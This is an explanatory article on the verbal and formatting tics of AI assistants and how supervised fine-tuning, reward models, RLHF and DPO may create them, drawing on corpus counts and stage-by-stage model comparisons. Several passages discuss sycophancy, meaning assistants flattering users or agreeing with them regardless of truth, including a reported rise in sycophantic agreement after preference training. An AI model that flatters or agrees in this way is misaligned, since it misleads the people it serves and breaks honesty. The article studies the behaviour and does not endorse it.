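# What the stylistic tics of AI assistants reveal about the preferences learned in post-training

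## What is a stylistic tic, and how does post-training work?

A *stylistic tic* is an expression or pattern that a model repeats with little regard to whether the context calls for it. Many readers now recognise the tics of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which overuse certain words and sentence patterns, add unnecessary bold type and bullet points, attach the same cautions to everything, and compliment the person asking. Tics are tiresome to read, but researchers also study them for what they may reveal about training. Developers train an assistant toward answers that people, or other models, have preferred, so a habit that no developer asked for may come from something the training rewarded by accident.

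Suppose that someone asks how often to water a cactus in winter. An invented answer in the typical manner might run:

> Great question! Watering a cactus in winter isn't just about keeping a schedule, but about understanding the plant's natural rhythm. Its ability to go without water is a testament to its resilience. Here's what to know:
>
> - **Frequency:** Water about once a month.
> - **Soil:** Let it dry out completely first.
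>
> It's important to note that every plant is different, so consider asking a local expert.

Two facts in the reply are useful, and they would fit in one short sentence. The opening compliments an ordinary question. The next sentence uses the "not X but Y" pattern, denying a view that nobody held in order to announce a grander one. "Testament to" is a stock phrase, about thirty times as common in the model-written English of *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) as in a comparable human corpus. The bold labels and bullets organise too little material to need organising. The closing caveat uses "it's important to note", which Wikipedia's editors list among the signs of AI writing, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. The advice that follows it would fit any plant. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* adds em dashes, subheadings and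 emojis to the signs that internet users commonly cite.

### When a habit counts as a tic

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and users' complaints, defines a verbal tic as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". A single answer, such as the one about the cactus, can show only that a pattern is weakly tied to what the context needed, and somebody has to judge what that was. To show that the pattern is recurrent, an investigator has to find it across comparable conversations or many times within one long conversation.

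That second requirement is why counting words is not enough. A technical manual has to repeat its terms, and reassurance may be exactly right for someone who has just described a bereavement. "The leak isn't in the pipe but in the valve" has the same grammar as the cactus sentence, but a plumber who says it is telling the customer where the leak is. Wu and colleagues therefore propose two measures: the share of answers in which a pattern occurs, and the share in which at least one occurrence is unnecessary or out of place. If 300 of 1,000 answers open with praise, and readers judge the praise fitting in 60 of them, the figures are 30 percent and 24 percent. A script can calculate the first figure in seconds, but the second requires people to read the answers, and they will sometimes disagree. The human writing used as a baseline must also serve the same purpose as the answers, since an encyclopedia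 article and a support conversation follow different norms.

The review sorts tics into seven kinds and attaches to each a question about context, paraphrased here:

| Kind of tic | Typical form | What to ask of the context |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preference | "delve", "intricate" | Do people writing in this genre use the word as often? Does it make a needed distinction? |
| Stock framing | Set openings, closing summaries, offers of more help | Does the frame help the reader of an answer this long? |
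| Rhetorical template | "Not X but Y", inflated significance | Does the structure advance the argument? |
| Praise and validation | "Great question!" | Is the praise in proportion, and did the model assess the underlying claim? |
| Canned empathy | The same reassurance for different troubles | Does it address the particulars? |
| Local repetition | A clause or explanation that keeps coming back | Does the repetition teach or sum up anything? |
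| Excessive elaboration | Preambles, headings, caveats | How much relevant information does the reader get for the effort? |

Praise is closely related to *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful, but the two require different evidence. Phrase counts measure wording, while a test for sycophancy has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. A phrase count can miss an assistant that flatters a user once in original wording, and it can flag one that uses clichés while correcting a user's mistake.

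### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues the text it is given instead of answering it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a base model with a post-trained one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

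*Post-training* covers everything that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the recipe that later developers built on. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The company then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts, in a stage called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but only on answers of the desired sort, so it can pick up their manner as well as their content.

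AI models can write the examples instead of people. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an SFT collection of more than two million prompts for Olmo 3, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, which published all of its training data. For part of the collection, the developers replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

The stage after SFT uses *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They had to guess the intentions of users they had never met, and any two of them agreed about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI had them prioritize helpfulness when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models,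 so the labels used to train InstructGPT followed a somewhat different standard from the labels used to evaluate it.

A pair records which answer the rater preferred, but not why or by how much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that pairwise comparisons can hide how strongly a rater felt. If the chosen answer was more accurate, longer and more cheerful than the rejected one, the label doesn't show which of these differences influenced the choice.

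### Turning choices into a score

The next step is a *reward model*, a model that gives any answer a single number. Developers usually take the SFT model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a score, and fit the scores to the recorded choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

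$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Say the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that A wins 69 percent of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50 percent. Now let two answers be equally good, and let a bulleted list add 0.2 to one of them: the prediction moves to 55 percent, a tilt that nobody would notice in a handful of comparisons.

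Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss for each pair as $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B, so a choice the model gave a low probability changes the scores more. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data about 72 percent of the time, and those of other contractors about 70 percent of the time.

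*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then uses the score to train the model. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert notes that SFT updates the model token by token, while RLHF works on the level of the whole response. A compliment at the top of a good answer is therefore reinforced along with the rest of the answer, until enough answers without the compliment score just as well.

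A single score also has to represent helpfulness, honesty, safety and whatever else the developer wants. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) traces overly stylised and sycophantic answers partly to this compression. Along with the qualities the developer meant to reward, the score can reward a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with high ratings without making an answer better.

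Developers have long known that a policy trained too hard against a reward model can produce strange text that scores well. They usually limit this with a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty lowers an answer's reward by an amount that grows as the policy makes that answer more likely than the starting model did. A setting called β controls the penalty's strength. A large β keeps the policy near the starting model, where the reward model is most reliable, and preserves more of the policy's variety. The penalty is optional, and Ettinger and colleagues left it out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. They call this common practice and saw no instability as a result.

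*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known form of the best policy under a KL penalty and rearranged it, so that the policy itself supplies the reward:

$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer y for prompt x, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the starting model. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the chosen answer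 and halved that of the rejected one still predicts the rater's choice with only 53 percent confidence, so training continues to widen the gap. The model can learn any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, whether in substance or style.

### Judges that are models

Much of the comparing no longer involves people. An *AI judge* is a language model that compares or grades answers, often with a *rubric*, a written list of what a good answer should do. Judges are cheap and fast, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that they may pass on their own biases. In one large portion of Olmo 3's preference data, GPT-4.1 decided which answers were chosen and which were rejected. Another portion, of about the same size, used no judge. The chosen answers came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a small model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, on the assumption that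 the larger model usually does better.

Olmo 3 then went through reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Open-ended conversation has no such check, so an AI judge scored those answers between 0 and 1. Commercial developers tend to repeat the training process with new preference data and new reward models each time, which makes it harder to tell when a given habit first appeared.

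### Four meanings of "learned preference"

When people say that an assistant has learned a preference for bullet points or for praise, they may mean any of four things, and some of these can be true when others are false.

"The preferences learned in post-training" may mean what raters like, but raters differ. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and do not claim that it is aligned to "human values" at large. Pooling more people does not remove the difficulty. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the pooled score reflects who was in the sample and how the method combined their votes.

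"Preferences" can refer to the choices recorded in the dataset. In half of Olmo 3's pairs, the preferred answer is the one from the larger model. Larger models write longer answers, and the GPT judge also favoured longer answers, so the data favoured length whether or not any person did. Ettinger and colleagues noticed this and kept only the conversational pairs in which the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens.

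"Preferences learned in post-training" may mean what the reward model scores highly, which depends on more than the dataset. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The pretrained models they were built on already showed the same difference.

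Or they may mean what the trained model tends to write, which can also differ from anything visible in the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO, although nobody had picked the preferred answers for agreeing with the user. Pairs that contrasted a large model's answers with a small model's produced more sycophantic agreement than pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

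A tic is direct evidence only of what the trained model tends to write. An assistant's habit of opening with "Great question!" could have come from a rater's taste, the mix of answer pairs used in preference training, a quirk of the reward model, or an example answer that the model imitated before preference training.

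## How much more often do models use these expressions than people do?

Published estimates range from a fifth of the human rate to more than a hundred times the human rate. Part of this variation is real, because models overuse some expressions heavily and others hardly at all. Much of the rest comes from differences in what researchers counted and whose writing they used for comparison.

The simplest measure is a rate, the number of occurrences per thousand or million words. Dividing a model's rate by the human rate gives a ratio, such as the thirty for "testament to". Ratios make rare words look important. If people use a word once per million words and a model uses it fifty times, the ratio is 50, but someone reading thousand-word answers will see the word in only about one answer in twenty. A word that goes from 5,000 to 10,000 uses per million has a ratio of only 2, but the same reader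 will see it about five more times in each answer.

The human writing used for comparison can also have a distinctive style. According to an account Gruber (2026) quotes on his blog, The Economist had four chatbots write versions of its articles from summaries, and also compared the chatbots' texts with journalism from CNN, the New York Times and others. Without that check, the magazine could have attributed to the chatbots differences that came from its own house style.

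### Biomedical abstracts before and after ChatGPT

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured changes in word use without needing a sample of model-written texts. They calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained a given word, using 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They then extended each word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024 to estimate how common it would have been if ChatGPT had not come out in November 2022.

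"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts in 2024 as expected from the trend, and "underscores" in about 14 times as many. The difference is more informative than the ratio for common words such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. World events also change vocabulary, but the words whose use jumped during the COVID pandemic were nearly all content words, such as "remdesivir". Of the 454 words whose use jumped in 2024, 379 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives.

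The 28 is easy to misread. It compares all abstracts from 2024 with a forecast, and people wrote many of those abstracts without help. From the combined excess of many style words, Kobak and colleagues concluded that at least 13.5 percent of the year's abstracts had gone through a model. Three researchers from the same group have since improved on that minimum. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the equation

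$$q = (1-m)\,p_{\text{human}} + m\,p_{\text{LLM}}$$

where q is the share of documents that contain a word, m is the share that people wrote with a model's help, and the two p's are the word's frequencies in unassisted and assisted documents. Nobody can observe $p_{\text{LLM}}$ directly, but it can't exceed 1, so

$$m \ge \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{1 - p_{\text{human}}}$$

In December 2025, 50 percent of the abstracts in their collection contained "these", against an expected 33 percent. This 17-point gap gives a minimum estimate of the share of abstracts written with AI assistance. Allowing for the third of assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway raises the minimum to 25 percent. The estimate for full papers that month reached 89 percent with a well-chosen set of marker words instead of one.

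The same equation gives a rough estimate of how common "delves" was in the assisted abstracts alone. In a collection that overlaps with the earlier one, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 31 percent of 2024 abstracts were assisted. At that share, "delves" was almost 90 times as common in assisted abstracts as in the rest. If the share was only 13.5 percent, it was about 200 times as common.

### People who have picked up the words

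Both calculations assume that authors who wrote without AI kept their old vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a "delve" that ChatGPT supplied from one written by a person who picked up the word from ChatGPT's prose, though they expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower.

Speech is a better place to look for AI's influence on people's word choice, because people seldom read a podcast conversation from a script. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analyzed 740,249 hours of recorded content and found that words like "delve" and "meticulous" were becoming more common, according to Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026). That fits the idea that people are copying AI but doesn't prove it, since fashions in words also change by themselves. "Causality is really hard to show", the linguist Tom Juzek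 says in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. Other writers now avoid the words that readers associate with AI, and Holzwarth and colleagues don't know whether copying or avoidance is stronger.

Counts from the open web have the same problem, because they mix text by models, text by people, and text by people who have read a lot of text by models. Pew Research Center found that "negative parallelism", the family that includes "not X but Y", rose from 0.87 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.36 in early 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that when Pew ran a detector over a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, one in ten showed signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing.

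### Grammar

Measuring a model's own habits requires text that the model certainly wrote. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues gave six models 500-word passages of human writing and had them write the next 500 words. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and several of Meta's Llama models. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the researchers then counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, which covers grammar as well as vocabulary.

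Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. These are the "-ing" clauses in sentences like "He danced around the ring, evading the blows." Models used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("evasion", "happiness"), one and a half to two times as often. GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent half as often as people. The ratios were much larger for some single words. Reinhart told WHYY that ChatGPT wrote "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and "palpable" 95 times as often.

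The small ratios may matter more, because every page contains nouns and clauses. A classifier using all the features together correctly identified which of seven sources (the six models or a person) had written a text 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing among equal groups. But grammatical counts don't measure whether a clause was needed, and Reinhart's study left out punctuation and formatting.

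Writing style varies between people, and even between pages by the same person. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) accounts for this by dividing the gap between model and human text by the usual variation between two consecutive passages of human text. A difference that looks large as a percentage can be no bigger than the difference between one page of a book and the next.

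### Which tics do the 2026 models have?

The largest comparison of recent models comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compares 10,000 web articles that people wrote before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. It defines a "tell" as a word, phrase or "frame" (a pattern with gaps of up to three words) that a model uses at least twice as often as people do, if it is common enough to count. Druck found nearly 13,000 tells. In October, *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (Graphite, 2026) added Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on September 22.

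| Expression | Model | Times the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| "this matters" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 116 |
| "less like a … and more like" | Claude Opus 5 | about 105 |
| "why … matters" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 92 |
| "rather than simply" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 |
| "dependable" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 |
| Intensifiers ("absolutely", "highly") | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 |
| Corrective framing ("rather than", "not just") | GPT-6 Astra | 12 |

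Astra's ratio of 12 covers a whole group of common constructions, so readers will probably notice their overuse more than that of some single phrases with three-digit ratios. The largest ratios may be missing from Graphite's published comparisons, which leave out expressions that never occur in the human articles, since calculating their ratios would require dividing by zero.

Meanwhile, the average strength of 11 well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", fell by 21 to 50 percent across the three developers' models, and Astra now uses these expressions 29 percent less often than people did. Opus 5.5 uses em dashes 99 percent less often than its predecessor. Druck told Franzen (2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*) that his guess is that developers test for the habits people complain about.

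New expressions have replaced the old ones. Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 does, while Opus 5.5 writes "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did. The total number of tells fell only slightly, from 2,666 to 2,548. At OpenAI, Astra has slightly more tells than GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45 percent of the tells found in either model appear in both. Anyone who uses a list from 2024 to look for AI writing will miss most of these tells.

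Totals like 2,548 need care because each model is in effect one author, and Graphite compares it with the average of a large crowd. A novelist compared with thousands of other writers would also have a long list of expressions used at twice the average rate. Someone would need to measure a few individual people the same way to tell how much of the 2,548 is peculiar to machines. A model's overall vocabulary can also change independently of its list of tells. Franzen reports a divergence score that compares how often two collections of text use every word, and lower scores mean closer matches. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052 against the human articles, down from 0.064 for Opus 5. Astra scored 0.109, slightly worse than Sol.

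### "Rather than" in research papers

A count of a sentence template is harder to trust than a count of a word, because the same string can be used in different ways. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) checked this carefully for "rather than" and similar expressions in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (NLP is natural language processing). They had grown tired of reviewing papers that kept saying what they did not do.

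In a comparison of 4,744 papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026, "rather than" rose sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per thousand words, while "instead of" became less common. The pattern "X, not Y" rose about tenfold after correction for false matches. The raw count showed only a fourfold rise, but when GPT-6 Sol checked samples of the matches, 38 percent of those from 2019 were real examples, compared with 94 percent of those from 2026.

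Because many authors in 2026 write with a model's help, Zamaraeva and colleagues also had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For 200 papers from 2019, GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" 1.98 times per thousand words, compared with 0.11 in the originals, a ratio of 18. For 200 papers from 2026, the rates were 2.24 and 1.06, a ratio of about 2. The ratio fell mainly because the phrase became more common in the originals, so a comparison with present-day "human" writing can hide most of a tic. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used the phrase no more often than the 2019 originals did, so the habit is recent in OpenAI's models.

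Counting only one expression can also miss a switch to a similar one. When GPT-6 Sol responded to a critical review by revising its papers based on 2019 titles, "rather than" fell slightly, to 1.84, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77.

Wu and colleagues' second measure is whether the phrase was out of place, which frequency alone doesn't show. Two of them labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing where each came from. The first found 1.6 percent of the 2019 uses annoying and 11.5 percent of the 2026 uses, while the second found none and 8.3 percent. Combined with the rise in frequency, the first annotator's labels imply about fifty times as many annoying uses per thousand words, although the 2019 figure rests on four labels. The annotators seldom picked the same sentences, and both expected the newer papers to annoy them more. Even so, a typical paper now contains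 so many uses that each annotator would find at least one annoying in about half of the 2026 papers.

### Genre and prompt

Web articles and research papers provide no human rate for "Great question!" or for canned reassurance, and their rates for other expressions may not hold in other genres. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) compared how often three sizes of Claude and people used emphatic corrections of the "not X, but Y" family in seven genres. The models used 33.5 per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for people, but only 1.3 in informal questions and answers, compared with 8.2 for people. The rates were almost the same in encyclopedic prose.

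These results are suggestive at best. The model samples contained about twenty short passages per genre, the human speeches were by Lincoln, Jefferson and others from earlier centuries, and neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres. The detector may also be unreliable. In an Italian version, about 82 percent of the matches in model text were correct, but only 17 percent of those in human text were, because the human writers were usually using "not" and "but" in ordinary ways. If the English version has a similar fault, it overstates the human rates several times over. The models' excess in speeches would then be much larger than measured, and most of their shortfall in questions and answers could disappear.

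The prompt also affects how often models use these expressions. Graphite used one fixed prompt and didn't ask the models to imitate people or avoid known tells. In Boggia's Italian tests, a one-line instruction cut the use of the corrective figure by between half and nearly three-quarters. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that even when models were asked to make only minimal edits to people's essays, adjectives rose by 40 to 87 percent and pronouns fell by 31 to 56 percent. When people revised essays themselves, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent.

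## Which stage of training introduces the tics?

Some developers publish a copy of their model from each stage of training. In these models, much of the recognisable assistant style is already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then strengthens parts of the style and makes it more uniform. The preferences of raters and reward models may still have shaped the earlier style, because many of the answers in fine-tuning datasets come from assistants that had already been through preference training elsewhere.

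The basic method is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Both had the same pretraining, so a habit that appears only in the post-trained version probably arose in post-training. Reinhart and colleagues' study of grammar had already pointed to post-training. As Boggia notes, it found that instruction-tuned models differed more from human writing than base models did.

### One opening, three continuations

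Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison of this kind in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They collected 500 pieces of human writing, 100 each from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, fiction and opinion pieces. For each piece, they compared the author's continuation of the opening with one by a base model and one by its post-trained version. They kept a model's continuation only if its length was within 20 percent of the author's, and discarded base-model text that had broken down into nonsense.

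Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 98.5 percent of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2 percent of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5 percent and 2.9 percent. Anand and colleagues also searched about 600 billion tokens of mostly pre-2023 text for word-for-word matches. For each word of a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in that text. In news articles, these runs averaged 11.7 words for the human authors, 7.8 for the base models and 5.3 for the post-trained models. The order was the same in all five genres.

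A base model can get a low score without writing like a person, because a detector trained mostly on assistants' prose may miss other machine text. Detectors also don't count em dashes or compliments, so their scores are only indirect evidence about any one tic.

The prompts also differed. The base models received raw text to continue, while the post-trained models were asked to write a piece on the subject, beginning with the given words. Anand and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by giving three post-trained models the raw text as well. Their detection rates were still higher than those of the base versions, by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The difference in prompts explains part of the gap, and possibly most of it for Qwen.

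### Removing the difference from inside the model

Anand and colleagues then looked for the style in the models' internal activity. As a model writes, each of its layers reads and updates a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers had each base model and its post-trained version continue 25 openings, and averaged the activations at every layer. Subtracting the base average from the post-trained average gives a direction, which they scaled to length 1:

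$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{post}} - \mu_{\text{base}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{post}} - \mu_{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

While the post-trained model wrote new text, they removed whatever part of each activation x lay along that direction:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5). The component of x along v is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7 times v from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the same operation removes only the component along v.

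Each layer yields its own direction, so the researchers tried them all and kept the one whose removal lowered Pangram's detection rate most. On 500 new openings, the rate fell by between 73 and 98 percentage points for seven of the 11 models. It fell from 100 percent to 2 percent for Gemma 2 9B, and from 99.8 percent to 26.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The drop was 36 points for Mistral 7B and less than 10 points each for Tülu 3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and the smallest Qwen model.

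Using Pangram to help choose the direction favours a good result on Pangram, but scores from two detectors not used in the choice also fell for all 11 models, though usually by less. Removing random directions from four of the models lowered Pangram's rate by at most 1.6 points. In those four models, then, a single direction accounts for much of what Pangram detects.

The direction encodes more than style, however. The altered models often wrote more directly, with less rhetorical structure and formatting, and an AI judge still preferred their text to the base models'. But it rated them about three-quarters of a point below the unaltered assistants for fluency and relevance, on a five-point scale. In one failed case, an essay on traditional Chinese values lost its academic polish but also became ungrammatical, and contained the phrase "that's change". Post-training teaches a model to write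 competently and to write like an assistant at the same time, and this method can't fully separate the two.

### What each stage adds

Two of the model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 (which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1), have published versions from after SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Anand and colleagues repeated the removal at each stage. The table shows how many percentage points Pangram's detection rate fell as a result, with a minus sign where it rose.

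| Genre | Tülu 3: SFT | DPO | Final | Olmo 3: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College essays | 51 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 1 |
| Fiction | 56 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| News articles | 12 | 12 | 28 | −23 | 3 | 11 |
| Opinion pieces | 36 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 59 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 22 | 14 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that SFT generally has the strongest effect, while later stages add effects in some genres, especially news and abstracts. Tülu 3 fits that pattern, but Olmo 3 doesn't. Removing the direction from Olmo 3's SFT version made its text more detectable in four of five genres, and the largest drops in detectability came from removing it from the DPO version or the final one.

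Even for Tülu 3, the numbers measure how much of the style removing one direction can eliminate at each stage, not how much style the stage added. Pangram flagged 99 percent of the finished Tülu 3's text before the removal and 93 percent after it, so the style was still present despite the zeros in the later columns. It may have spread across many directions during DPO, so that removing one had little effect.

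In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured style itself at each stage of training. They cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories partway through and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue them. They then used a separate model to convert the style of each text into numbers, limiting the influence of subject matter as far as possible, and calculated how far the continuations were from the original endings.

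| Version | Distance from human style | Variation between stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After SFT | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Final | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model's style varied six times as much as that of *New Yorker* writers. SFT eliminated most of that variation and moved the style away from the human one, and DPO moved it further in the same direction. The prompt also changes between the base and SFT stages, as in Anand and colleagues' comparison, so SFT's share of the movement may be overestimated. The step from SFT to DPO doesn't have this problem.

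Li and colleagues also had each version continue the same opening five times. The stylistic variation among the five fell to 83 percent of the base model's level after SFT, and to around 40 percent after DPO. Preference training plays a larger role by this measure than by the distances. A pattern has to recur to count as a tic, and in this model DPO was the main reason that continuations of the same opening resembled each other.

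Specific habits show the same mixture. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the differences between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 in stock openings, stock closings and headings became pronounced during SFT. By the final stage, those differences had grown further, while differences in list density had shrunk. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks that Tülu 3 had learned from its SFT data and found that later training strengthened some and weakened others. The quirks generally persisted, and the researchers found no simple rule to predict which would strengthen and which would weaken.

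### The same methods with different data

Part of the disagreement between models may come from their data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two lines of Olmo 3 that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but on different data. The "Think" line reasons at length before it answers, and the "Instruct" line answers directly.

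The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. In the Think line, SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 4 percent. In the Instruct line, the losses were 38 percent at SFT and 23 percent at DPO. The Think line's SFT answers came from only two models, which may explain why SFT narrowed its output so sharply and left little for DPO to remove. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT version. It also covers only meaning, and the variety of wording often held steady or rose. Still, it gives reason not to blame a training method for an effect that depends on the examples.

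Some evidence points directly to preference data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian". The words are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, but they occur in preference data that all current models have probably used, though commercial developers don't publish their training data. If the models did use this data, a small dataset has had a large effect on what they write.

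### Em dashes and markdown

Most explanations of individual tics rest on weaker evidence, because nobody outside the companies can test the base versions of the leading commercial models. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Freeburg suggests that models' use of the em dash comes from markdown, a notation that uses plain characters to mark headings, bullet points and bold type. Models learn from a great deal of markdown text, in which dashes mark boundaries between parts of a document. Freeburg proposes that pretraining on this text gives models a habit of marking boundaries, and that RLHF then determines how strong the habit is. When a user asks for plain prose, models drop the headings and bullets but can keep the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation.

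Freeburg had 12 models write thousand-word essays on everyday topics, first without any instruction about format and then with an instruction to write flowing prose without markdown. These are some of the results, in em dashes per thousand words:

| Model | Developer | No instruction | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.09 | 0.19 |
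| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per thousand words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range. The instruction nearly eliminated em dashes from Claude's essays but barely affected GPT-4.1's. In a further test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per thousand words when the prompt explicitly banned them.

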